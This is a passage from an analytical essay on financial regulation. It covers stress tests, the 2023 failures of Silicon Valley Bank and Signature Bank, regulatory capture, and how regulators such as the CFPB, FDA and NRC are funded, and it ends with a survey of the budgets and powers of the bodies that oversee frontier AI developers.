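2. It uses its own models, and detailed data from each bank, to estimate the bank's losses and income over about two years.
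3. It works out the lowest point that the bank's capital would reach.
4. It turns the fall into a requirement for that bank.

Since 2020 the last step has followed a formula. Leaving out an extra charge on the very biggest banks, it is roughly:

*required capital = 4.5% + fall in capital under stress + one year's planned dividends*

All the terms are percentages of risk-weighted assets, and the last two together can't be less than 2.5%. Suppose a bank's capital falls from 12% to 8.5% in the test, and it plans dividends worth 0.5%. It must hold 4.5 + 3.5 + 0.5, or 8.5%. A bank with riskier loans would lose more in the same imaginary recession and would have to hold more capital.

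The first stress test, in early 2009, is the best evidence that the method can work. The Federal Reserve told ten of the nineteen largest banking groups to raise a combined $75 billion of extra capital, and private investors supplied most of it within months. Publishing each bank's estimated losses helped end the suspicion that had frozen lending in 2008. But the Treasury had promised to provide capital if investors wouldn't, which must have reassured people at least as much as the estimates did.

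Later stress tests made it easier for supervisors to refuse banks' requests. The Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plans to pay more to its shareholders in 2012 and 2014, whereas the OCC had warned Citigroup in 2005 and then let it carry on. According to Tarullo, the tests have often raised the capital that large banks must hold in practice. The large banks also survived the 2020 pandemic, though huge government support for their borrowers makes that weak evidence of their resilience.

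A stress test can reveal only the dangers its designers thought to include. OFHEO had tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with a published model that it left unchanged for years, and both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over. The Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario was a recession in which interest rates fell, but the banks that failed the next year were in trouble partly because rates had risen.

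### Three failures in two months

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, mostly on deposits from technology start-ups. It put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. Such bonds almost never default, but SVB's had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates cut their value by about 6%. Rates rose by more than four percentage points in 2022.

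At the end of that year, SVB reported $15 billion of capital. If it had valued its bonds at market prices, it would have reported about minus $3 billion. The rules let all but the largest banks leave such losses out of their capital until they sold the bonds. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, against about 45% across the industry, which gave its customers a strong reason to withdraw their money. On 9 March 2023, a day after SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on a bond sale, they withdrew over $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, and regulators closed it.

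Signature Bank in New York, which had taken large deposits from cryptocurrency firms, failed two days later. First Republic failed on 1 May. Its uninsured depositors had seen the other two banks fail, and Tarullo thinks First Republic might have survived if those banks had.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of its supervision of SVB, and the FDIC (2023) reviewed its own supervision of Signature. At least nine months before each bank failed, examiners had found serious weaknesses in how it was run.

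| Step | SVB (Federal Reserve) | Signature (FDIC) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds to downgrade management | Examiners discussed it in autumn 2021 | Second half of 2021, in the reviewers' later judgement |
| Examiners tell the bank its governance is weak | May 2022 | May 2022 |
| Formal letter on those findings | 31 May 2022 | 23 January 2023 |
| Downgrade of management | 17 August 2022 | 11 March 2023 |
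| Bank closes | 10 March 2023 | 12 March 2023 |

After SVB's downgrade, the supervisors planned an informal enforcement agreement with the bank. It was still a draft 205 days later, when SVB closed.

### Thresholds and nerve at Silicon Valley Bank

SVB's story is partly about regulators' authority. A 2018 law relaxed the treatment of mid-sized banks, and the Federal Reserve then raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. That delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. In *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve lists this loosening among four main causes, but acknowledges that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, instead blames inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises in *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*. Inflation and rate rises explain why bonds did badly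 in 2022, but every bank faced those conditions, and few had combined as many long-term bonds with as many uninsured deposits as SVB.

Supervisors were short of resources while SVB was growing fastest. The hours they spent on the bank fell between 2017 and 2019, and examinations paused during the pandemic. The examiners came from a pool that mostly covered small and regional banks. After SVB passed $100 billion in assets in early 2021, the San Francisco Fed asked for a team of 20, but it had only 15 at the end of 2022. That was still five times the size of the SEC team that supervised Bear Stearns, a bigger and more complicated firm.

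By its final year SVB had a reasonable number of supervisors, and they were finding problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, excluding consumer matters. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data or information security. Six concerned liquidity, all of them about plans, tests and limits rather than the deposits themselves. One, from November 2022, concerned interest rates. According to Tarullo's account of the inspector general's conclusions, the supervisors seem to have been reassured by the safety of government-backed bonds.

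The most striking evidence concerns supervisors' willingness to act. They told the reviewers that after 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before criticising one, though no written policy required this. In 2021 they told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its technology, then dropped it because they thought the policymakers of the time wouldn't pursue it. That autumn they considered calling SVB's governance deficient, but decided they lacked support for it, partly because another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. The Board in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

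This account suited Barr, a Democratic appointee, because it put much of the blame on his Republican predecessor. Jeremy Newell, a fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the Fed had released a "selective and incomplete" record. Newell had his own interest, but his complaint has some merit because the unfinished enforcement agreement dates from Barr's time in office. Tarullo points out that the weaknesses at all three banks persisted under appointees of both parties.

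### Signature's empty chairs

The staff shortage was much clearer at Signature. The FDIC authorised three posts for the bank's dedicated team in 2017 and five from 2018 to 2021, when Signature's assets reached $118 billion. The team had at least one vacancy 60% of the time, and 17 people served on it in about six years. Across the New York region, an average of 40% of the 61 posts for examining large banks had been vacant or filled temporarily since 2020.

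The vacancies led to fewer and slower reviews at Signature. Its supervisors planned 19 reviews of particular subjects for 2017 but only seven for 2021, although the bank had nearly tripled in size. They cancelled or postponed 14 of the 49 they planned over those years, generally for lack of staff. A review was supposed to take about 105 days from start to formal letter, but 17 of the 36 that ended in a letter took at least 250. In March 2022 the FDIC finally sent experienced people to look at how the bank was run, and they found basic failings that had probably been there for years.

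But the FDIC had approved these posts and couldn't fill them, so Congress was not to blame. Officials cited New York's cost of living, better pay elsewhere and the demands of the job. When the lead examiner's five-year term ended in 2021, the agency advertised the post twice without finding a qualified applicant. For most of 2022, a manager did the job on top of his existing work. A larger budget would have helped only if the FDIC had spent it on making these jobs more attractive.

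Vacancies don't explain the worst delay either. The experienced team gave Signature its findings in May 2022, but the team's managers held back the written version until they had finished the report for the previous year. That report, sent in December, called the board's oversight satisfactory. The letter with the team's findings, that governance needed improvement, followed about 40 days later. Signature's response was due on 9 March 2023. The bank asked for more time, and regulators closed it on 12 March.

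The FDIC's reviewers called the shortages significant but still held the New York managers responsible for setting priorities. The agency's inspector general made six recommendations, and the FDIC planned to act on all of them by March 2024 (FDIC OIG, 2023). The recommendation to rethink how the agency attracts, keeps and allocates staff remained open after the other five had closed, according to the inspector general's record for the *Material Loss Review*.

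### Where the weakness lies

Adrian and colleagues examined the same failures and a decade of IMF reviews of national regulators. Countries had made good progress on capital and liquidity rules, and supervisors had become better at monitoring risks and running stress tests. Progress on supervision as a whole was much slower, above all in correcting and punishing banks. The economists blame this partly on factors outside the agencies, namely unclear mandates, weak independence, too few resources and a lack of legal protection for supervisors whom a bank might sue. They also criticise supervisors for treating international minimum standards as maximums and for neglecting banks that look too small to matter.

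In a 2025 follow-up, the ECB's Roberta Nesti used 60 of these country reviews to examine inspections inside banks. Inspections were the second-largest weakness among supervisory techniques in advanced economies, partly because supervisors had limited staff and relied too much on remote monitoring. American bank regulators had learned much the same lesson in the 1980s.

Tarullo is gloomier, because he thinks supervision will keep failing from time to time even under leaders who want it strict. Hardly anyone lobbies for tougher supervision in good times. In January 2006 the bank regulators proposed guidance on risky commercial property lending, and members of both parties attacked it at a hearing that September. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many with heavy losses on such loans.

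Tarullo's most original argument is about bank examiners. Agency leaders can't watch what each examiner does, so they issue lists of priorities. An examiner who neglects the list to pursue an unusual problem at one bank risks a rebuke, and if superiors reject the concern, the bank may learn that it can ignore that examiner. Tarullo has asked many supervisors why the fear of a later failure doesn't outweigh these risks. They generally answered that any given bank will probably not fail, while displeasing the boss would hurt them right away. A keen leader who adds more priorities may therefore leave examiners even less time to notice new problems.

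SVB's long list of findings fits this theory well. But the theory still rests largely on failures and conversations, and Tarullo accepts that supervision works fairly well most of the time. He is also unconvinced by the common charge that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of getting a job there, since banks have reason to hire rigorous examiners.

Money matters more to Tarullo's argument than its emphasis on incentives suggests. After 2008, the Federal Reserve built a system for the eight most important American banks in which senior supervisors, economists and market specialists compare notes and can raise half-formed worries informally. Tarullo thinks this system is better able to catch new dangers, though staff told him it had grown rigid. He wouldn't extend it to other banks, mainly because there aren't enough experts to run it. He would rather have the agencies build an AI system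 to flag unusual risks. Human supervisors would have to investigate each warning, and their superiors would have to put their decisions on record. Career concerns wouldn't keep an AI system from issuing a warning, but he admits that the idea is speculative.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The agencies have been shrinking under President Trump's second-term appointees. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by 30%, from about 500 people to 350, by the end of 2026. In April 2025 the FDIC had announced plans to cut about 1,250 jobs, a fifth of its workforce. The OCC was cutting jobs while a new law gave it the added task of overseeing stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had about 4,200 employees, down from 5,000 a year earlier.

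Supervisors' priorities have also changed. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor at the Federal Reserve, said in June 2025 that supervisors had focused too much on processes and documentation, and should concentrate on material financial risks. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed a definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice with much the same focus. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began requiring special approval for examinations that compare several banks at once. It has also decided to let banks see and comment on its stress test models and scenarios in advance.

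SVB's case partly supports Bowman's complaint, since supervisors there wrote up problems with password controls and planning documents while the bank's bonds lost value. Tarullo agrees that examiners can be fussy about procedure, but he calls the new approach "badly misguided" because poor risk management is often the only visible sign of future losses. He also warns of a kind of stealth deregulation, in which leaders leave a rule in place but tell examiners to stop looking beyond formal compliance with it.

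In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its rating system so that a large bank can count as "well managed" despite a deficient grade for governance, as long as its grades for capital and liquidity are satisfactory. In August 2022, seven months before SVB collapsed, supervisors gave it passing grades for capital and liquidity but a deficient one for governance. SVB lost its "well managed" status because of that grade, but apparently would have kept it under the new system.

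The capital rules the agencies proposed in March 2026 would loosen requirements for banks overall, but they would require more banks to count losses on bonds they haven't sold. That requirement would have exposed SVB's position much earlier.

It is too early to judge the results. By December 2026 the oldest of these changes had been in place for less than two years, and borrowers can keep repaying a carelessly made loan until the next downturn.

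## Who controls a regulator's money

The appointees who cut the bank regulators' staff in 2025 and 2026 also narrowed what examiners look for and relaxed the test for a well-managed bank. Before 2008, Congress also kept the CFTC's staff small and took most derivatives out of its authority. People who blame underfunding and people who blame lost powers may therefore be describing the same cause, because politicians who want less regulation can withhold money, remove powers, appoint a chief who is reluctant to regulate, or do all three.

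### Why the weaknesses come together

Suppose a mortgage rule would cost 20 large lenders $500 million a year and save 50 million borrowers $1 billion. The benefits exceed the cost, but each lender would lose $25 million and so has reason to spend heavily on lobbying, while each borrower would gain only $20. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak notes that broad campaigns can still win while a law is in the news. But they rarely have the staff to keep visiting an agency while it writes the detailed rules. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, counted 475 meetings over about five months and thought that more than 90% were with large institutions or corporations.

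Strict regulation is even harder to defend during a boom. Before any loans go bad, people can easily see that it stops somebody from getting a mortgage, but nobody can point to a failure it prevented.

Legislators can use a yearly budget to steer an agency without passing a new law. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), the political scientists Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found that the Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases followed the preferences of the senators who oversaw it, although the commission had a reputation in the 1970s for attacking industries without regard for Congress. When less sympathetic senators replaced those senators, Congress restricted the commission's powers and briefly let its funding lapse in 1980.

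Sometimes the threat of a budget cut is enough to make a regulator weaken a rule. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, wanted to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to companies whose books they audited. He later said that members of Congress had threatened the agency's budget over the plan. In November 2000 the SEC settled for a weaker rule that restricted some services and made companies disclose what they paid their auditors. That year Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

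The threat of a budget cut can influence a regulator even if no cut follows. Suppose a chairman with 3,000 staff thinks a new rule carries a 50% risk of a budget cut that would eliminate 10% of their jobs. The expected loss is 150 jobs, so the chairman might drop the rule out of sincere concern for the agency's other work. The accounts would then show steady funding, and an inquiry would probably blame a lack of will, although the chairman had dropped the rule out of fear for the budget.

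### Capture through jobs and through outlook

In the traditional theory of capture, officials favour an industry because they stand to gain. Their agency may be funded by the industry's fees, the industry's allies in Congress may control the agency's budget, or an official may want a better-paid job at a bank. Kwak thinks officials can also come to see the world as bankers do without expecting any reward, which he calls cultural capture. In his account, they trust people who seem like them, defer to people with wealth or prestige, and dislike disappointing people they meet every week.

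Much of his evidence comes from psychology and economics experiments. In one, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. He also tells of a bank executive in 2010 who mistook a visitor from the bank's usual regulator for a member of the new consumer bureau's team. The visitor answered, "No, I'm one of you".

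Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when a question is complicated and the agency has little capacity to study it. For example, when banks asked to use their own risk models to set their capital, officials had to choose between crude rules that everyone knew were wrong and new mathematics backed by Nobel laureates. Officials who couldn't check the mathematics had to rely on the reputation of its supporters. If Kwak is right, a shortage of expertise can lead regulators to defer to the industry.

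He admits that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, as his opening example shows. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the OCC proposed a regulation that classified late fees as interest, which meant that only South Dakota law applied to them, because Citibank had put its card business there. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won. This looks like a regulator helping a bank it supervised, but an honest official could also have believed that freeing banks from 50 sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper.

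Some evidence on bank supervision points against Kwak. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that banks took more risk after their local supervisory office closed. If familiarity made examiners soft, the banks should have taken less. The examiners who dealt with Washington Mutual, a thrift, complained for years, but their superiors failed to back them. Relationships at the top of an agency may matter more than friendships between examiners and bank staff.

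### Lobbying and votes before the crash

Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, matched federal lobbying reports with records covering about 90% of American mortgage lending. They identified lenders that had lobbied on mortgage and securitisation bills, either themselves or through a parent company or affiliate. These lenders spent about half a billion dollars lobbying on such issues between 1999 and 2006.

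In the same city and year, the lobbying lenders made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes than other lenders did, by 0.15 times income. The average loan was 1.97 times income, so for a borrower earning $50,000, the difference adds $7,500 to an average loan of $98,500. Lobbying on unrelated financial issues, such as money laundering, was associated with smaller loans, so the pattern doesn't just reflect a general interest in politics. When a state passed a law against abusive lending, the lobbying lenders cut their loan-to-income ratios more than others did.

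Igan and colleagues also found that loans went bad more often in 2008 in areas where the lobbying lenders had expanded fastest, and that these lenders were more likely to receive bailout money. But they warned against concluding that lobbying caused the risky lending, because lenders that already wanted to take risks had the most reason to lobby. Their comparison between lenders would also miss what might have been lobbying's most important effect. If lobbying blocked a strict federal law, every lender benefited, including those that never hired a lobbyist.

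They also report that 93% of the bills to tighten lending rules between 1999 and 2006 never became law. That is weak evidence of lenders' influence, because about 95% of all bills in a typical Congress fail. The passage of two major bills to encourage mortgage lending, in 2000 and 2003, is better evidence, although lending to first-time buyers was also popular with voters.

House votes were also linked to both money and popular demand. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2010), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, studied two votes from 2008. Members who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the bank rescue, and members with more defaulting constituents were more likely to vote for mortgage relief. Many economists who had no campaigns to fund also supported the rescue, so a vote for it isn't proof of corruption.

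*The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (2013), a later paper by the same three economists, examines the boom itself. From 2002, mortgage companies increasingly gave money to representatives from districts with many subprime borrowers. Both the contributions and the number of such borrowers became better predictors of votes on housing bills. Lenders and the people who wanted their loans were on the same side, so a representative who opposed easy credit would have annoyed both. Capture by industry therefore only partly explains why strict regulation had so little support.

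### Does the revolving door make regulators soft?

The "revolving door", the movement of people between regulators and the firms they regulate, is common in finance. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. But the best studies of American financial regulators provide little evidence that officials commonly trade leniency for jobs.

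In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced bank regulators' careers through publicly available CVs. More regulators moved into banking when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. The economists think banks hire former regulators for what they know, which is worth most when enforcement is strict. Hiring for that reason could still encourage officials to write complicated rules that only they understand.

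*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), a study of 336 SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found that the prospect of a private job was mostly associated with tougher enforcement, possibly because lawyers wanted to advertise their skill. In Washington, however, there was some evidence that lawyers with such prospects eased off. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, who compared state and federal examiners at the same banks, found no evidence that the revolving door explained the state examiners' leniency.

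The evidence of favours is stronger at the patent office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that patent examiners approved more applications from the firms that later hired them. A patent examiner decides alone on many similar applications from identifiable employers, which makes favours easier to do and to detect than in a bank examination, where a team writes the report and superiors review it.

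The revolving door may have hurt bank supervision more by taking away experienced staff than by making officials lenient. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for private firms during booms, when supervisors most needed experienced people. Better pay would help, but a ban on taking industry jobs might make the problem worse by discouraging able people from joining an agency.

### How each source of money has failed

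| Source of money | Examples | Who can squeeze it | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | SEC, CFTC | Legislators, every year | Too little money until after a scandal |
| Levy on firms that can switch regulator | OTS, OCC | Firms that threaten to leave | Pressure to be lenient |
| Levy on firms that can't switch | Britain's FSA, Iceland's FME | The agency's board, or legislators and industry | Cheap supervision, by choice or under pressure |
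| Central-bank money | Federal Reserve, consumer bureau | The agency's own head | Money that nobody uses |

Appropriations give elected politicians control over public spending. They can rise quickly when voters are angry, as the SEC's did after Enron, but that anger comes after the damage. Low appropriations do not necessarily reflect a shortage of public money. In 2000 the SEC collected almost $2.3 billion in fees from the securities industry, about six times what Congress let it spend, and the Treasury kept the difference. Presidents of both parties have proposed paying for the CFTC with fees on the firms it oversees, but Congress has never agreed. Congress held the agency's budget at about $250 million for four years from 2015, so inflation reduced its value each year.

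A levy frees an agency from that yearly vote, but it causes another problem if firms can choose which agency to pay. Washington Mutual's importance to the OTS's budget is the best-known example. Kwak calls the OTS perhaps the worst offender among the bank regulators and says it apparently promised lax treatment to attract fee-paying "customers". Regulators also compete on price. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge state-chartered banks for examinations, so a state charter usually costs less than a national one.

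Some evidence suggests that regulators compete for banks by being lenient. In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), Marcelo Rezende found that regulators gave newly arrived banks better ratings than similar banks they already supervised. The Dodd-Frank Act now makes it hard for a bank to switch regulators while it is under a formal enforcement order, but a bank can still switch before its regulator issues one.

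Firms that can't switch regulators can't make that threat. This is why Congress in 2008 let OFHEO's successor set its own charges on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without waiting for an appropriation. But the British and Icelandic cases show that having firms that can't leave isn't enough. Britain's FSA could have charged banks more but preferred to stay small, while Iceland's regulator wanted to charge more but needed a change in the law that the banks had helped to resist. A levy therefore works best when the agency sets the rate and someone outside the agency checks that it is neither too low nor too high.

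A regulator funded by the central bank doesn't depend on the legislature or the firms it oversees for money. The Federal Reserve had this independence and was still slow to respond to bad mortgages, which shows that independent funding doesn't make a regulator determined to act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a newer agency funded by the Federal Reserve, shows that such funding also doesn't help when the agency's own head doesn't want to spend it.

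### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Dodd-Frank Act lets the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ask the Federal Reserve for the amount the director considers "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, up to a cap. Congress deliberately kept this money outside yearly appropriations, according to *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory in Rise Economy* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Goodwin.

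A trade group for payday lenders argued that the arrangement was unconstitutional, because the government may spend only what Congress has appropriated. An appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a particular source for particular purposes, and that the Dodd-Frank Act met this definition.

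The ruling upheld the funding method, but Congress could still cut the amount. In July 2025 a tax and spending law lowered the bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. The new limit was $445 million, compared with $785.4 million in 2024, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026).

By then the bureau's leadership was trying to shrink it. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became its acting head in February 2025. He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter because it had about $700 million in reserve. Mick Mulvaney, who held both jobs in 2018, had done much the same. The administration also tried to dismiss up to 90% of the staff, but a federal judge temporarily blocked the dismissals in March 2025.

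In November 2025 the Justice Department went further and argued that the bureau could not legally request any money from the Federal Reserve. By law, the money must come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department took to mean profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022, as rising interest rates increased what it paid to banks. If it takes in $100 billion and spends $110 billion, its earnings are $100 billion if the word means revenue, but zero if it means profit.

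Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled on 30 December 2025 that "earnings" meant everything the Federal Reserve takes in, not just its profits. She observed that the bureau had kept receiving money "seamlessly" after the Fed's losses began, Banking Dive reported. She called the Justice Department's narrower interpretation an "unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks White House from defunding CFPB as agency was about to*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) defended the department's interpretation and argued that hers raised a serious constitutional problem. The department's interpretation isn't absurd, since companies often use "earnings" to mean profits. But it would have made a consumer regulator's existence depend on interest rates, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

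Vought then requested $145 million to last until the end of March. A judge in California ordered him to keep requesting funds (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules*, 2026), and in September a third judge found the attempt to halt the funding unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). An appeals court had meanwhile blocked a revised plan to dismiss about two-thirds of the staff at once (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026).

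In July, shortly before his term ended on 1 August, Vought urged a House panel to restrict the bureau's funding and authority further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. The administration has since paused the dismissals so that its nominee for director, the Capital One executive Brian Johnson, can decide whether to pursue them. A Senate committee approved his nomination by 13 votes to 11 in September (Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026)).

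The courts kept the money coming, but they did not bring back the supervision it used to pay for. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, has the following figures:

| CFPB activity or staffing | Change since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Examinations under way | Closed 83% |
| Enforcement cases | Dropped 57% |
| New enforcement cases under the new priorities | One, against 8 to 56 a year in the past |
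| Staff, January 2025 to July 2026 | Down 679, or almost 40%, through retirements and voluntary departures |
| Further plan, now in court | A workforce 67% smaller |

The bureau told GAO that the changes would reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its legal authority. It also said it would leave more firms to state regulators with "ample authority", but it has not defined the term, so nobody can tell which firms will lose federal supervision. It has stopped taking part in examinations with groups of states.

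A new administration is entitled to different priorities, and the bureau's critics had long complained that its funding left it accountable to nobody. But the bureau's leaders stopped work before the money ran short, then used a legal theory about the money to try to make the stoppage permanent. In a few years, someone who looked only at the budget might conclude that the bureau had done little because it was underfunded.

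### Fees for new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. By the early 1990s companies and patients were complaining about long delays, and a 1992 law let the agency charge companies for reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines, such as finishing 90% of standard reviews within 12 months.

The law let the FDA spend the fees only on reviewing drugs, and collect them only if Congress kept the agency's ordinary funding above a minimum. Without the second condition, Congress could have cut that funding by a dollar for every dollar of fees, and reviews would have gone no faster.

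The money sped up drug approvals. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years of life.

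The deadlines may have done harm, however. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely as others to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and few drugs are withdrawn, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But rushing to meet a deadline probably has some effect on quality.

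The fees also shaped which work got done. Until 2002 the FDA could not use them to monitor drugs already on the market, so reviews grew while safety monitoring still depended on money from Congress. Industry representatives negotiate the performance goals with the agency every five years, before Congress renews the fees. Companies will pay for quick decisions but have much less interest in paying someone to look for problems with products they already sell.

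### Fees for nuclear reactors

Since 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress still decides how much it may spend. OFHEO's funding worked the same way and had the same weakness, which is that a budget cut saves money for the industry but almost none for taxpayers.

Fees did not make the NRC independent of Congress. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that set the agency's budget, threatened to cut it by about a third unless the agency changed how it regulated. He thought the NRC burdened safe plants with trivial paperwork. Within two years the NRC introduced a new inspection system that concentrated on the risks most likely to cause an accident. Domenici may have been right about the paperwork, and American reactors ran more reliably in the following years.

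In late 2001, NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection, but they let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that the staff had let the plant run largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown. No one has shown that the fees caused this decision. More money would not obviously have helped either, because the staff already suspected the danger and had the authority to close the plant.

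Fee recovery has had a clearer effect on new technology. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so the first company with an unfamiliar design pays for the agency to learn about it. GAO estimated in 2015 that certifying a new reactor design could cost $50 million to $75 million in NRC fees alone. Congress responded with a 2024 law that cut the hourly charge for advanced reactors by more than half. General taxation is a better way to fund this learning, because the public and later applicants also benefit from it.

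### What a funding rule can protect

A good funding rule can protect an agency from a slow or hostile legislature. The FDIC could spend more as soon as banks began to fail in 2008, whereas the SEC had to wait for Congress after Enron. A rule can also stop firms from escaping by changing regulators and a legislature from cancelling out the money a levy provides.

Funding a regulator through fees can make its income grow with its work. The OCC charges banks mainly according to their size, so its income rose during the boom, but its staff barely grew. Keeping examiners would have required a separate commitment on staffing, and hiring people with the right expertise would also have required competitive pay.

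Independent funding did not protect regulators from the cuts since 2025. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the CFPB don't need Congress to approve their funding each year, but they fared no better than the SEC, which does, because the appointees who ran them wanted to shrink them.

In June 2026 all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore and guarantee the CFPB's funding (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). A guaranteed minimum budget would stop a director from depriving the bureau of money by refusing to request it, and would make it easier for a successor to start again with experienced staff. The director could still close examinations and drop cases, because neither requires a budget cut.

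## What AI regulators have now

Most of the public bodies that oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are only a few years old. The American and British testing bodies can examine a model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission has far stronger powers, but could not enforce them until August 2026. California and New York have passed laws that mainly require disclosure and carry small fines.

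| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Who pays | Power to see | Power to stop | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | $10 million | Very few | Taxpayers, by yearly vote | None: developers volunteer | None | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | About $400 million for all its work | Roughly 1,000 for all its work | Yearly vote, partly offset by fees on mergers | Subpoenas | Court orders and settlements | Mainly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule |
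| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | Over 125 in 2025 | EU budget | Can demand documents and access to models | Can restrict or withdraw a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Over 100 technical staff | Taxpayers | None: developers volunteer | None | None |
| California, under SB 53 | No separate agency | Existing state offices | Taxpayers | Published safety plans, incident reports | None | Up to $1 million a violation |
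| New York, under the RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not yet running | A new office | Charges on large developers | Safety plans, incident reports | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### The American testing centre

The Biden administration founded the American centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

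The centre tests models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks, but it can't make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for giving the government access to some advanced models before release. That framework is also voluntary, according to Mondaq (2026).

The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The SEC spent about $253,000 per employee in 2007. At that rate, the centre's budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. If those 40 worked only on the six companies that signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, each company would have six or seven people overseeing it. Britain's FSA had about as many people overseeing the Royal Bank of Scotland before the bank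 failed.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then also became the centre's acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

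In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

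Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since an agency can gain staff and still lose the freedom to publish what it finds. The details of the new arrangement come from anonymous sources, but the missing reports are already a loss, because customers and legislators can't judge the tests without them.

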